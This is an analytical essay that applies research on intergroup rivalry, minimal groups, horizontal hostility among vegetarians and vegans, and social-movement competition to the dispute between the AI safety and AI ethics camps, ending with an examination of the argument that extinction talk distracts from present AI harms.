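Freud conceded that his name for the phenomenon, "the narcissism of minor differences", did little to explain it. Nobody tested the idea in the form he gave it, and it is hard to see how anyone could have, because he offered no way to measure whether a difference is minor or to predict which neighbours will feud. Later psychologists kept his observation and looked for a better explanation.

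### Social identity theory

Around 1970 Henri Tajfel, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, tried to find out how little it takes to make people favour their own group. He and his colleagues asked 64 schoolboys aged 14 and 15 to estimate how many dots had flashed on a screen. They then assigned each boy to a group at random, but told him that his group was based on his estimates. In a second experiment, with 48 boys, the groups were supposedly based on whether each boy preferred paintings by Paul Klee or Wassily Kandinsky.

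Each boy then divided small sums of money between two others, whom he knew only by code number and group. He could not give himself anything. Psychologists call these minimal groups because they had no history or quarrel and their members never met as groups. Most boys still gave more to their own group.

In one set of choices, the options ranged from 7 points for a member of the boy's own group and 1 for a member of the other group, to 19 for his own and 25 for the other. Each step along that range added one point for his own group and two for the other. A boy who wanted the most for his own group should have chosen 19 and 25, but the boys' choices leaned measurably towards options that gave their own group less money but left it better off compared with the other group.

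Tajfel and John Turner built social identity theory on these results in 1979. People take part of their self-image from the groups they belong to, so they want those groups to compare well with others. They mostly compare their group with ones that seem similar, because outdoing a very different group adds little to their self-image. This makes similar groups more likely rivals than very different ones.

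Other researchers have replicated the basic finding many times, but it shows favouritism rather than hatred. When Amélie Mummendey and colleagues later asked people to distribute bursts of unpleasant noise instead of rewards, the bias largely disappeared. The theory's account of motive is also less well supported than the experimental finding. If people favour their group to feel better about themselves, low self-esteem should increase favouritism, and favouritism should raise self-esteem. Rivera, Vu and Backstrom (2024), in *Self-esteem, ingroup favoritism, and outgroup evaluations*, note that a major 1998 review of both predictions found mixed results.

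Marilynn Brewer proposed a different motive in 1991, which she called optimal distinctiveness. People want both to belong and to stand out, and these needs conflict. A group satisfies both when it is large enough to give its members company and small enough to set them apart. If a bigger category absorbs the group, members lose that distinctiveness and try to redraw the boundary. In laboratory groups, Brewer and Geoffrey Leonardelli found that people assigned to a minority identified with it more strongly than people assigned to a majority did with theirs.

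Brewer's theory suggests one source of friction in AI. The definition of AI safety that Harding and Kirk-Giannini set out covers any project to reduce harm from AI, so it would put the whole near-term camp under its rival's name. Near-term researchers might resent that even if they had no objection to any particular safety project. They could also have a practical objection, because whoever controls a field's name has some influence over what it studies.

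### When similarity becomes a threat

People who want their group to be distinctive feel threatened by a very similar group. Psychologists call this distinctiveness threat. The expected response, called reactive distinctiveness, is to try to push the similar group away. The opposite hypothesis, reflective distinctiveness, is that people simply respond to the differences they see, so groups that are clearly unlike each other should draw the sharper line.

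*Intergroup distinctiveness and differentiation* (Jetten, Spears and Postmes, 2004) combined 60 tests of whether the distinctiveness of groups affects how much people favour their own. The overall effect was not significantly different from zero, so it is not a general law that similar groups turn on each other.

The average combined two opposite patterns. In tests of behaviour, such as sharing out rewards, people favoured their own group more when the other group was similar (the reactive pattern). In tests of judgment, such as rating the groups' qualities, they favoured it more when the other group was clearly different (the reflective pattern).

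Jetten and colleagues also examined four factors that Tajfel and Turner had expected to matter: how strongly members identify with their group, whether the comparison concerns something relevant to them, whether the other group is relevant, and what relations between the groups are like. Only identification made a reliable difference. People who identified strongly with their group reacted against similar groups, while people who identified weakly distinguished more between groups that really were different.

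This result is the most useful in the literature for thinking about the AI camps because it helps predict who will be hostile. Someone who publishes on fairness but thinks of herself as a statistician should have no special dislike of safety researchers for being similar to her. Someone whose career, friends and public reputation all depend on one camp is more likely to feel that dislike. Such people probably also do most of the public arguing, which could make the camps look more hostile than their ordinary members are.

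Rivalry may also be worst between groups that are moderately distinct. *Defining dimensions of distinctiveness* (1998) tested the prediction that groups favour themselves most when they are different enough for members to see two groups but similar enough for the comparison to matter. The AI camps fit that description well, with separate conferences and heroes but many of the same opponents. But most pairs of groups that people would call rivals fit it too, so the fit is weak evidence unless someone first measures how distinct the camps are.

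### Vegetarians and vegans

Judith White and Ellen Langer extended the theory in 1999 to predict which of two similar groups will be more hostile to the other. They studied minority groups and argued that a minority will be cool towards a similar group that is more mainstream than itself and warmer towards one that is less so, a pattern they called horizontal hostility. Outsiders may confuse the more mainstream group with one's own, which blurs the boundary between them and makes one's own group look larger and more ordinary. A more radical group doesn't pose this risk, and being associated with it even helps to set one's own group apart from the majority.

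This research and their later work found the pattern in Jewish congregations, football teams and small political parties in Greece. White thinks earlier psychologists missed it because they studied groups two at a time. According to Harvard Magazine, lesbians and gay men who judged an artist's portfolio gave an average score of 5.9 if they believed the artist was lesbian or gay, 5.2 if bisexual and 5.0 if heterosexual. The bisexual artist gained almost nothing from being closer to the judges. But if the judges had disliked a similar group more than the majority, the bisexual artist would have scored lower than the heterosexual one.

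In *Horizontal Hostility*, White, Schmitt and Langer (2006) tested the idea with 76 vegetarians and 37 vegans, who rated their own group and the other, with or without a prominent reminder of the meat-eating majority. The reminder made vegetarians more positive about vegans and vegans more negative about vegetarians. The theory predicts this asymmetry, but the finding rests on very few people, since the 37 vegans were divided between two conditions.

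In another of their experiments, reminding students at Dartmouth College of the mainstream lowered their opinion of a similar but more mainstream college, compared with other colleges. Reminding them of a wider minority identity they shared with that college raised their opinion of it.

A larger study had less clear results. In *Horizontal Hostility among Non-Meat Eaters*, Rothgerber (2014) surveyed 431 vegetarians and vegans and separated those who avoid meat for ethical reasons from those who do it at least partly for their health. He reasoned that health vegetarians are closest to the mainstream, ethical vegetarians further away and vegans furthest. In half of the survey versions, people rated omnivores first, which reminded them of the majority.

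As predicted, ethical vegetarians who had just rated omnivores felt closer to vegans, whose diet is stricter, than to health vegetarians, who ate much as they did. On a seven-point scale, they gave vegans an average of 5.37 and health vegetarians 4.38. Without that reminder of omnivores, the averages were 5.61 and 5.45, a negligible difference.

When nobody had mentioned omnivores, ethical vegans preferred ethical vegetarians to health vegetarians, by 5.63 to 4.89. Under the theory, vegans should have been hardest on ethical vegetarians, the group most like them. Vegans who had rated omnivores first gave both kinds of vegetarian lower ratings and no longer clearly distinguished between them. Rothgerber concluded that people's reasons for avoiding meat often mattered more to these judgments than what they ate.

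The hostility he measured was mild, as every group's average rating of every other group was above the midpoint of the scale. Reminding people of omnivores also lowered their ratings of their own group, so part of the fall in scores may come from the order of the questions. He recruited mostly through a vegetarian organisation, whose followers probably care more about the subject than most vegetarians do.

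Rothgerber's explanation of why ethical vegetarians are cool towards health vegetarians is only partly about identity. Health vegetarians may weaken the moral message by giving omnivores the impression that avoiding meat is a lifestyle choice. An ethical vegetarian with no anxiety about her identity could still object to that, because it would make it harder to change what people eat.

The near-term camp's complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public has the same structure. It could in a sense be called distinctiveness threat, but it could also be well founded.

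### Which AI camp is the mainstream one?

To apply horizontal hostility to AI, one must first decide which camp is nearer to the mainstream. This turns out to be difficult.

If the mainstream is the technology industry, the long-term camp is closer to it than the near-term camp. The heads of the leading companies signed the long-term camp's extinction statement, and many of its members work for those companies. The near-term camp should therefore be more hostile, and it apparently is. Häggström expected the two camps to tell each other to get out of the limelight about equally often, but found that such calls come overwhelmingly from AI ethics. Safety researchers who complained to him objected to being told to stop talking, and hardly ever to ethicists' work. Häggström belongs to the long-term camp and relied on his own reading and conversations, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found the same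 asymmetry when they classified research papers.

If the mainstream means respectable opinion among academics and officials, the long-term camp was the eccentric one for most of the 2010s, and the theory predicts that it would have been the aggressor. Yet Crawford was already criticising that camp in 2016, and nobody of similar standing in it seems to have been attacking her work. Supporters of the theory can choose whichever definition fits, so the asymmetry is poor evidence for the theory unless they choose before looking at the data.

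It is also unclear which groups are closest to each other. Häggström points out that people have proposed every possible alliance of two among ethics, safety and accelerationism against the third. He wants ethics and safety to unite against the accelerationists. Émile Torres groups safety with accelerationism, arguing that the two share intellectual roots and that safety advocates would join the race to superintelligence as soon as they thought they had solved alignment.

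The third pairing was at a public Munk Debate in June 2023 on whether AI poses an existential risk. Yann LeCun, whom Häggström counts as an accelerationist, and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist he counts as an AI ethicist, argued that it does not. Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued that it does. Melanie Mitchell is not related to Margaret Mitchell, whom Google dismissed.

If Torres is right, the two camps aren't similar, and theories about similar groups don't apply to them. An essay reposted by the technology site OODA Loop makes a related objection to journalists who ask about the "schism" between AI safety and AI ethics. Its author calls the framing ahistorical. The author may be correct about the history, although a psychologist might see the essay as a clear case of reactive distinctiveness, since it insists on a boundary that outsiders had blurred. But an account of the rivalry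 explains little if it treats every denial of similarity as further proof of similarity, because no denial could then count against it.

### Telling identity from disagreement

The rival explanation is that the camps fight because they really disagree and the stakes are high. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found two broad views among them, of AI as a controllable tool and of AI as an uncontrollable agent. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with the long-term camp's basic concepts. This suggests that some of the distance between the camps comes from unfamiliarity rather than from tribal feeling or a considered difference of opinion.

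Training may explain more of the rivalry than group loyalty does. Bo and colleagues found that AI researchers disagreed about which kinds of research with human subjects produce valid evidence, largely because some of them were unfamiliar with such methods or had different ideas of what counts as knowledge. But these views did not consistently follow group loyalty. Several of the technical researchers interviewed criticised their own field's habit of reducing complicated harms to a single score. People defending their group would be less likely to do that, although the interviewees had volunteered for a study on the subject and so may not be typical. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh leave open whether some of the tension comes more from such inherited habits than from conflicting values.

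Most of the history fits both explanations, because people who disagree deeply also tend to form separate groups. Researchers who focus on long-term risks read different books and go to different conferences partly because they think extinction is a serious possibility. But the two explanations lead to different predictions in a few cases.

| Question | If identity drives the hostility | If disagreement drives it | What is known about AI advocates |
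|---|---|---|---|
| Whom do they attack most? | The neighbouring camp | Those furthest away on the substance, so accelerationists | Anecdotes, which conflict |
| Who is most hostile? | Strong identifiers, even among people with the same beliefs | People with the most opposed beliefs, however loosely they belong | Open |
| What does a reminder of the technology industry do? | Makes the more radical camp cooler towards the more mainstream one | Nothing, or it warms relations by recalling a common opponent | Open |
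| What happens if their beliefs converge? | Strong identifiers find new differences to stress | Hostility fades | Open |
| Which camp attacks more? | The one further from the mainstream | The one that thinks the other's work does harm | The near-term camp, according to Häggström and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh |

Only the last prediction has had anything like a systematic check, and the result doesn't show which explanation is right. Near-term advocates believe that talk of extinction damages their cause, while few long-term advocates believe that bias audits damage theirs, since most regard them as useful work on a smaller problem. The near-term camp therefore has more reason to object, even if identity plays no part. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's category of "radical confrontation" also includes papers that reject the other field's framing with arguments, for example by pointing out that deployed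 systems often don't work well enough to escape anyone's control, so a count of papers in that category measures disagreement at least as much as dislike.

Long-term and near-term advocates have spent a lot of energy on each other, and may well have insulted each other more than they have insulted Andreessen. This need not come from a threat to their distinctiveness, since people also argue with those they meet and might persuade, and worry about rivals for the same newspaper space or time with a minister. *Intergroup threat and outgroup attitudes* (2006), a meta-analysis, lists distinctiveness threat as just one of several kinds that psychologists have studied, including realistic threat (to a group's resources or power) and symbolic threat (to its values). Competition for money and members would produce hostility between similar groups even if nobody cared about being distinctive. Vegetarians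 and vegans were a good test case for Rothgerber partly because they have few material resources to compete for.

The Munk debate is slight evidence that these groups turn on each other because they disagree. Mitchell and LeCun are not obvious political allies, but they agreed on the motion and argued on the same team. If the motion had been about regulating companies, the teams would probably have been different.

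Strength of identification would be a better test, because the identity theories predict that people who identify more strongly with their camp will be colder towards the other. A researcher could ask a few hundred people from both camps how central the camp is to who they are, how likely they think an AI catastrophe is, how serious they consider present harms, which policies they support, and how they feel about the other camp and about accelerationists. If stronger identification predicted more coldness among people who gave the same answers on risk and policy, that would be evidence for the identity theories. If it predicted nothing after accounting for those answers, the disagreement explanation would look much stronger. The surveys of AI researchers described above asked about beliefs and methods, and did not measure identification or hostility in this way.

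An experiment would be even better, since strong belief may itself cause strong identification. White's design would be easy to adapt. Half of the participants would rate the technology industry before rating the two camps, and half would not.

Convergence between the camps offers a test, outside the laboratory, of whether disagreement or identity causes the rivalry. Forecasts of when dangerous AI will arrive have shortened so much that the camps have less to dispute about timing. If disagreement is the cause, relations should improve as the facts become harder to dispute. If identity is the cause, the most committed members of each camp should start to emphasise whatever still separates them, such as their politics or their history. *more evidence x risk amplifies action against current ai*, a post on an effective altruism forum, argues that the camps already differ more in style than in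 policy. People in AI safety talk about agents and utility functions, while people in AI ethics talk about fairness and accountability, but the author sees no sign that this affects what they recommend.

Rothgerber's study of vegans gives some reason to doubt that agreement on policy will be enough to end the rivalry. Ethical vegans preferred people who avoided meat for ethical reasons to those who avoided it for their health, at least when nobody had mentioned omnivores. Similarly, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their "Stochastic Parrots" co-authors agreed with several of the pause letter's recommendations but condemned its philosophy.

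People who work with the other side may also face criticism from their own. A separate pair of experiments in *Evaluation of Ingroup Disloyalty Within a MultiGroup Context* (Rothgerber, 2014) found that vegans judged disloyal members of their own group more harshly than other groups did, especially when they were thinking about the mainstream. They were also harsher than vegetarians when outsiders saw the disloyal act. If the AI camps resemble vegans in this respect, a researcher who signs a public joint letter would risk more criticism from colleagues than one who quietly co-writes a paper.

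### The trouble with calling it narcissism

An outsider who attributes the dispute to the "narcissism of minor differences" is also judging the argument, because the phrase implies, usually without any stated reason, that the differences are minor. Whether AI might kill everyone within a decade is about as large a disagreement as two people can have. For someone in jail because of a faulty face match, the question of whether her case deserves attention now is about as large.

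C. S. Lewis coined the word "Bulverism" for the habit of explaining how someone came to be wrong before showing that they are wrong. Both AI camps do it. Crawford's remark about affluent white men was a mild case, and Gebru and Torres's history of eugenics is a much longer one. On the safety side, Häggström offers three psychological explanations for why ethicists dismiss existential risk. In his account, some have joked about the *Terminator* films so often that they now believe the subject is silly. Many see society as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups, and find it hard to fit a danger that would kill everyone into that view. And safety advocates have confused them by talking about people thousands of years from now instead of saying that everyone alive is in danger.

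Häggström calls this the most speculative part of his essay, and the last of the three is a criticism of his own side. He also rightly argues that the risk is real before he turns to psychology. But he turns to it because, he says, ethicists rarely give good counterarguments, so something else must explain their view. That inference is hasty, because some people dismiss a claim without arguing when they think the burden of proof lies with whoever makes it, and a few weak replies in public debates don't show that no strong reply exists. A near-term advocate could apply the same reasoning to Häggström and ask what emotional need explains his belief in the end of the world.

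People can hold a true belief for bad reasons. If an experiment showed that half of the hostility between the camps came from a need to feel distinctive, that would be useful to anyone trying to get them to cooperate, but it would not change the probability that an advanced AI escapes human control or the number of people whom a biased system has harmed. Häggström accepts that there is a strong case for spending the money on something else if Meredith Whittaker is right to call existential risk a ghost story, but whether she is right depends on facts about AI.

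## How do allied campaign groups compete?

Organisations can be rivals even when their members get on well, because each has salaries to pay and they seek support from many of the same people. Zald and McCarthy (1979), in *Social Movement Industries*, analysed this rivalry in economic terms. They defined a social movement industry as all the organisations with relatively similar goals, just as an economic industry is all the firms that sell similar products. These organisations compete for sympathisers' money, time and loyalty, and each wants to be the one that sympathisers follow, even though they "ought" to cooperate because they want much the same thing.

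Whether the two AI camps form one industry depends on how similar their goals have to be. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) treated them as a single community. Belfield worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, but listed the Algorithmic Justice League and AI Now among the community's new groups, alongside OpenAI and the Centre for Human-Compatible AI. One of the community's successes was Google's decision in 2018 not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a US military programme, after 3,000 employees had signed a letter against it. Belfield credited such successes to a coherent shared culture and to a shortage of skilled staff, which gave employees bargaining power. The paper named whether the community would stay cohesive as a key question for further research, ten months before Timnit Gebru's job at Google ended.

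### What makes allies fight or cooperate

Zald and McCarthy listed several hypotheses, which they illustrated with cases but did not test. The most obvious is that conflict increases when money is short. Their example was the NAACP, the leading US civil rights organisation, and its Legal Defense Fund. The two separated in 1957 under pressure from the tax authorities, but the Fund kept the initials in its name. For 22 years donors confused them and often sent gifts meant for one to the other. The NAACP did not try to stop the Fund from using the initials until 1979, when money for civil rights groups was shrinking.

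Competition also depends on how much a group asks of its members. A group that asks for little more than a yearly subscription can share its supporters. About 30% of the members of Common Cause, which campaigns for open government, also belonged to the League of Women Voters. A group that expects people to organise their lives around the cause loses more when a member leaves. In the 1960s the Black Muslims fought a murderous conflict with the organisation Malcolm X founded after leaving them. By contrast, when a faction left the Sierra Club over tactics and founded Friends of the Earth, the Sierra Club lent the new group its mailing list.

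This resembles the finding by Jetten and colleagues that people who identify strongly with their group react most against similar groups. Effective altruism encourages people to choose their careers for the sake of the cause, so parts of the long-term camp are probably closer to the demanding type. Ordinary researchers seem to move more freely between the two fields, since many in Roytburg and Miller's data had used both fields' keywords.

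Zald and McCarthy expected groups to cooperate more easily if they do different but compatible jobs. During the Freedom Rides, in which activists challenged segregation on buses in the American South, the Congress of Racial Equality supplied riders and the NAACP strained its resources to defend those the police arrested. Shared board members and overlapping membership should also help, because they keep each group informed about the other and discourage open hostility. Funders can encourage conflict by choosing one winner from many proposals, or cooperation by paying for coalitions.

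A common enemy should also bring groups together. When the University of California restricted political organising on its Berkeley campus in 1964, Republican student groups joined left-wing ones in a united front. Members of the Southern Conference for Human Welfare, formed in 1938, came from organisations as different as the Baptist Church and the Communist Party, but they agreed on a minimum programme for the American South.

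The AI camps have had such an enemy since August 2025. Leading the Future, a network of political funding committees, launched that month with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry's agenda and oppose those who don't, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*. The article, published a few months later, found little cohesion between screenwriters striking over AI, towns protesting against data centres and researchers writing about superintelligence. The threat had evidently not been enough by itself to unite them, though they had had little time to build an alliance.

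### Specialisation and survival

Firms facing competition often look for a niche, and sociologists have asked whether campaign groups do the same. They borrowed the idea of resource partitioning from research on businesses such as breweries. When a few giant companies make beer for the average drinker, small breweries can survive by selling to people with unusual tastes, whom the giants don't serve.

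King and Soule (2008), in *Competition and Resource Partitioning in Three Social Movement Industries*, tested this on the American peace, women's and environmental movements. They used records of every protest the *New York Times* reported between 1960 and 1986, and limited the sample to groups active in New York State, according to AcaWiki's summary of the paper. They measured how narrow each organisation's goals and tactics were.

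They also used the Herfindahl index to measure how concentrated each movement was. The index squares each organisation's share of the total activity and adds up the results. Four groups with equal shares give an index of 0.25, while one group with 70% and three with 10% each give 0.52.

Competition led organisations to specialise in both goals and tactics. Concentration, where a few large organisations dominate a movement, had the same effect, but only on less established organisations. Specialised organisations were less likely to survive, except in highly concentrated movements, where the large organisations left gaps for them to fill.

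These results apply to AI only loosely. King and Soule identified organisations by their appearance at protests, so a group that gave up marching for lobbying might look as if it had closed. Most AI organisations publish research or advise officials and would hardly appear in such data. But a small institute that works only on face recognition, or only on deceptive models, faces the same basic problem. Its narrow subject distinguishes it from similar groups, but leaves it with few other supporters if interest in that subject fades.

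Expanding is also risky, because new members may not support a group's original work. In the early 1970s the American Civil Liberties Union, which had specialised in free speech cases, began opposing the Vietnam War and President Nixon and took up women's rights and abortion. It recruited tens of thousands of members by post. When it later defended Nazis' right to march in Skokie, Illinois, many of these members saw no reason to support a free speech case they disliked, and renewals fell drastically.

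PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, is taking a similar risk. Its organising director, Felix de Simone, told Transformer that it welcomes anyone worried about AI for any reason, provided they support its solutions. That condition may protect it from the ACLU's trouble, because its members at least agree on what they want.

### Frame disputes

Groups that work for the same cause also quarrel over how to describe it. Sociologists call an account of what is wrong, who is to blame and what people should do about it a frame. The sociologist Robert Benford studied peace groups in Austin, Texas, that campaigned against nuclear weapons in the 1980s. In 1993 he sorted their arguments into three types, which Benford and Snow (2000), in *Framing Processes and Social Movements*, describe:

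- diagnostic disputes, over what the problem is and who or what causes it;
- prognostic disputes, over the remedy;
- frame resonance disputes, over how to present the matter so that the most people will act.

The Austin groups all feared nuclear war but could not agree on its main cause. Different groups blamed general moral decline, runaway technology, the defence industry, capitalism, an outdated system of rival states, or one or both of the superpowers. Benford found that disputes throughout the movement affected which groups worked together and how members saw themselves. He concluded that these disputes had both harmed and helped the movement.

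The American movement against the death penalty shows how allies can tolerate a prognostic dispute, or a disagreement about what to do. One wing wanted to abolish executions and another, made up of litigators, tried to save clients one at a time, but each recognised that it needed the other.

All three types occur in AI. The exchange over the pause letter was partly diagnostic, since the letter warned about systems that nobody could control, while the "Stochastic Parrots" team blamed the companies that chose to build them. The long-term camp also has its own diagnostic dispute. De Simone complained that some of its members still see certain AI companies as "good guys", although he thinks all the leading companies are in the same race to the bottom.

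Campaigners disagree about whether to work inside companies, governments and think tanks or to build a mass movement. The insiders can point to President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, to Britain's AI Security Institute and to parts of the EU's AI Act. Their critics can answer that President Trump rescinded the order and that by late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its law.

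Members of the long-term camp also disagree about how to talk to the public, a resonance dispute. De Simone wants messages that appeal to both American parties, to avoid "at all costs" the partisan divide that developed over climate change. The writer Anton Leicht doubts that a popular movement can control its message and expects it to end up with misguided or unworkable proposals.

The distraction argument, that talk of extinction draws attention from present harms, can involve more than one type of dispute. A near-term advocate who thinks extinction very unlikely is disputing the diagnosis. Another might accept the danger but think that headlines about it help companies and confuse legislators, which is a dispute about resonance. The two positions call for different evidence, because a study of how the headlines affect public opinion could settle the second advocate's complaint but would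 have little bearing on the first's.

Benford and Snow use the term "frame dispute" only for arguments within a movement and treat attacks from outside as a separate subject. Émile Torres, who groups AI safety with its supposed opponents, would presumably call the pause letter exchange an attack from outside. If it was one, Benford's finding that internal disputes can help a movement may not apply.

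### Radical flanks

The public may blame a moderate group for what its more extreme allies do, but the group may also benefit from them. The sociologist Herbert Haines called both possibilities radical flank effects. In 1984 he published a study of donations to seven civil rights organisations between 1957 and 1970. Outside funding for the moderate ones rose steeply while parts of the movement became more militant and riots broke out in many cities. Haines concluded that militancy had made foundations, companies and other donors more willing to fund moderate leadership.

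The timing supports him, but in those years donors also watched police attack peaceful marchers on television and saw Congress pass major civil rights laws. Either could have encouraged them to give, even without the militants.

Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg reported two online experiments in 2022, one about animal rights and the other about the climate, with 2,772 participants in total. Participants read about a moderate group and another faction of the same movement. The description of the moderate group never changed. When the other faction used radical tactics, such as property destruction or violence, the moderate group seemed less radical by comparison, and participants identified with it more and supported it more. Radical demands alone did not have this effect.

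The experiments measured what people thought just after reading a short description, so they can't show whether the effect lasts or influences laws. They also measured support for the moderate group, which could rise even if the public became less sympathetic to the cause as a whole.

Outside the laboratory, the British group Insulate Britain blocked major roads to demand home insulation. This made it unpopular, and it said its direct action had not achieved its goals. Social Change Lab, which studies protest, credits it with greatly raising the profile of insulation, after which more moderate groups won changes in policy. Cathy Rogers, a researcher at Social Change Lab, told Transformer that violence can make a whole movement seem "tarnished".

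In late 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat from an activist, reportedly a senior member of the group Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence. Leicht had already warned that a popular campaign would risk linking reasonable safety organisations to "perceived crackpot protesters".

### Which AI group is the radical one?

Applying this research to AI requires knowing which group is the radical flank, and the answer changes with what one compares.

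| Compared by | More radical | More moderate |
|---|---|---|
| Demands | People who want to halt AI research, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Torres | Safety researchers inside companies; auditors who want a product fixed |
| Tactics | Hunger strikers outside AI companies | Nearly all researchers in both camps |
| Predictions | People who expect human extinction within years | The near-term camp; people who regard AI as normal technology |

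The two camps differ consistently only in their predictions. Yudkowsky and Torres are in opposite camps but make similar demands, which differ greatly from those of many people in their own camps. The most confrontational tactics of recent years have come from the edge of the long-term camp, though most of that camp is unusually reluctant to protest. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has said its demonstrations are often very small because people who understand the issue "tend to not like protesting". Michael Trazzi had been frustrated by a small, brief PauseAI protest before he went on hunger strike for a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices.

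Simpson and his colleagues found that a group's radical tactics could make other campaigners look more reasonable, but its radical demands did not. A hunger striker is therefore more likely than a professor who wants AI research stopped to have this effect. But the tactics in their experiments were property destruction and violence, and a hunger strike may be too mild to work the same way. Nobody has tested whether a frightening prediction makes other groups look moderate.

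It is also unclear who would benefit. The participants read about two factions of one movement, but the public may see AI safety and AI ethics as separate movements. In that case, a confrontational safety protest may affect only safety researchers. If the public sees a single movement, the protest could make bias auditors look sensible or discredit them.

Zald and McCarthy thought that officials prefer to deal with the groups that want less change, and that the excluded groups then accuse the others of selling out. If the camps are compared by their immediate demands, governments chose the more moderate one in 2023, as the theory predicts. That camp made the more extreme prediction, but the extinction statement contained no specific demands, while many demands from near-term advocates, such as compulsory disclosure of training data, would have burdened companies immediately.

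### Boundary work

Much of the argument between the camps concerns who counts as a serious researcher. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn called this kind of argument boundary work in 1983. He was writing about how scientists describe science to separate it from work they don't want it confused with. The Victorian physicist John Tyndall, for example, gave different but fair descriptions of science depending on which rival he wanted to distinguish it from. He stressed that science was practical and rested on observable facts when he compared it with religion, but that it was theoretical and sought knowledge for its own sake when he compared it with engineering.

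AI researchers do something similar. Near-term researchers ask the long-term camp for evidence from real products, but warn engineers against reducing harms to a single score. Both positions are defensible, and a person can sincerely hold both.

Critics also draw a boundary when they accuse companies of "safetywashing", or pointing to their safety research while they continue to build more powerful models. Anyone who uses the word claims to know what real safety work would look like. Critics who say that ethics teams do "glorified public relations" make the same kind of claim about ethics.

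Campaigners also distinguish between experts and the public. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, told Transformer that an alliance with broader anti-AI groups would be "overwhelmed by passionate people" who misunderstand the situation, citing arguments about data centres' water use as an example. Rogers thinks many technical and policy experts underestimate the public, and called some of them "very rude and dismissive".

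Boundary work can be self-interested and still be justified. In another of Gieryn's cases, Edinburgh anatomists and philosophers refused to accept phrenology, the study of character from the shape of the skull, as a science. They had positions to protect, but they were right about phrenology. Judging whether a safety researcher or an ethicist is right to exclude somebody therefore still requires examining the excluded person's work.

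### What rivalry is good for

Zald and McCarthy thought it naive to want to merge all these groups to save money and give the cause one voice, because leaders want their organisations to survive. They also thought a merger unwise, because a movement may do better with many organisations. Variety encourages new tactics and makes it harder for the authorities to suppress the whole movement.

Olzak and Ryo (2007), in *Organizational Diversity, Vitality and Outcomes in the Civil Rights Movement*, tested the value of variety using data on 292 black civil rights organisations between 1955 and 1988. The organisations reported 23 kinds of goal and 51 kinds of activity. For each year, Olzak and Ryo calculated the chance that two organisations picked at random had different goals, and the chance that they used different tactics. Each measure is one minus the Herfindahl index, which is a sum of squared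 shares.

More varied goals led to more protests in the following year. More varied tactics had no clear effect on protest but led to a larger federal civil rights budget. Olzak and Ryo suggest that new goals attract new kinds of supporters, whereas politicians respond when a movement lobbies and litigates as well as marches.

Adding organisations also helped only up to a point. The variety of goals increased until the movement had 127 organisations and then declined, while the variety of tactics peaked at 108. The proposed explanation is that competition eventually discourages new groups and closes existing ones. The exact numbers don't apply to AI, since they come from about 33 yearly observations of one movement in a period when much else was changing.

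The same study also found that funding from foundations and companies was associated with more varied goals, while larger memberships in the NAACP and in black churches were associated with more varied tactics. This may be more relevant to AI organisations, since most have few ordinary members and many depend on foundations. If the same pattern holds, they will have many different goals but too few ways of pursuing them, although tactics were what affected the federal budget.

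These benefits come from variety, and groups can differ without attacking each other. Levitsky (2007), in *Niche Activism*, argues that specialisation can even produce a shared movement identity. In Britain's campaign against the slave trade, which Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK takes as a model, some people lobbied Parliament while others built popular support. The ban came in 1807, twenty years after the main committee was founded, and many AI campaigners think they have far less time than that.

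Unity also has a drawback, because allied groups can jointly demand only what they all accept. The American peace movement of the 1980s was so varied that it looked for a minimal consensus for common protests, and *Political Mobilization and the Peace Movement in 1980s U. S. Society* describes the result as "inevitably moderate". The extinction statement of 2023 made a similar compromise to get its wide range of signatures.

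Open criticism has one advantage over polite coexistence, because rivals look for mistakes that friends overlook. Benford and Snow note that attacks from opponents often force a movement to explain its proposals more clearly. Complaints about the pause letter led the Future of Life Institute to state its concern for present harms more plainly in its FAQ than it had in the letter. The institute could respond because the complaints concerned the contents of a document. It could have done much less about the later charge that its ideas descended from eugenics.

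## Does concern about extinction draw attention from present harms?

In 2016 Kate Crawford complained that fear of superintelligence distracts people from discrimination, and this has become the near-term camp's standard objection to the long-term camp. The distraction argument holds that talk of existential risk takes attention and resources away from harms that AI already causes. Evidence can count for or against this causal claim, but for years most people who asserted or denied it offered none.

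Technology executives have also argued that concern about extinction draws attention from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs at Meta, who said that current problems with AI deserve our full attention. It also cites Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI developer Cohere and criticised the focus on existential risk at Britain's AI safety summit. Both executives wanted less talk of extinction, although near-term advocates often say that such talk suits the industry.

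### The argument and where it can fail

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument from newspaper articles and blog posts as two premises and a conclusion:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, lets companies steer public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to concentrate on AI that does not exist yet.
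2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harm that AI does today.
3. Therefore it distracts from the harm that AI does today.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to find a false premise. For each of the four effects, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it is happening, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would draw attention from present harms. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT caused both the investment and the fear of extinction. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated policy debates about their industries, while usually playing down the risks. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill about catastrophic risk but signed several about deepfakes.

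They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported but accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, removing bias and toxic language from training data may do little to prevent extinction.

Much of their evidence comes from single cases. Newsom's veto shows that a politician can resist a bill about catastrophe, but it doesn't show how many hours legislators spent on the bill instead of other work. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter.

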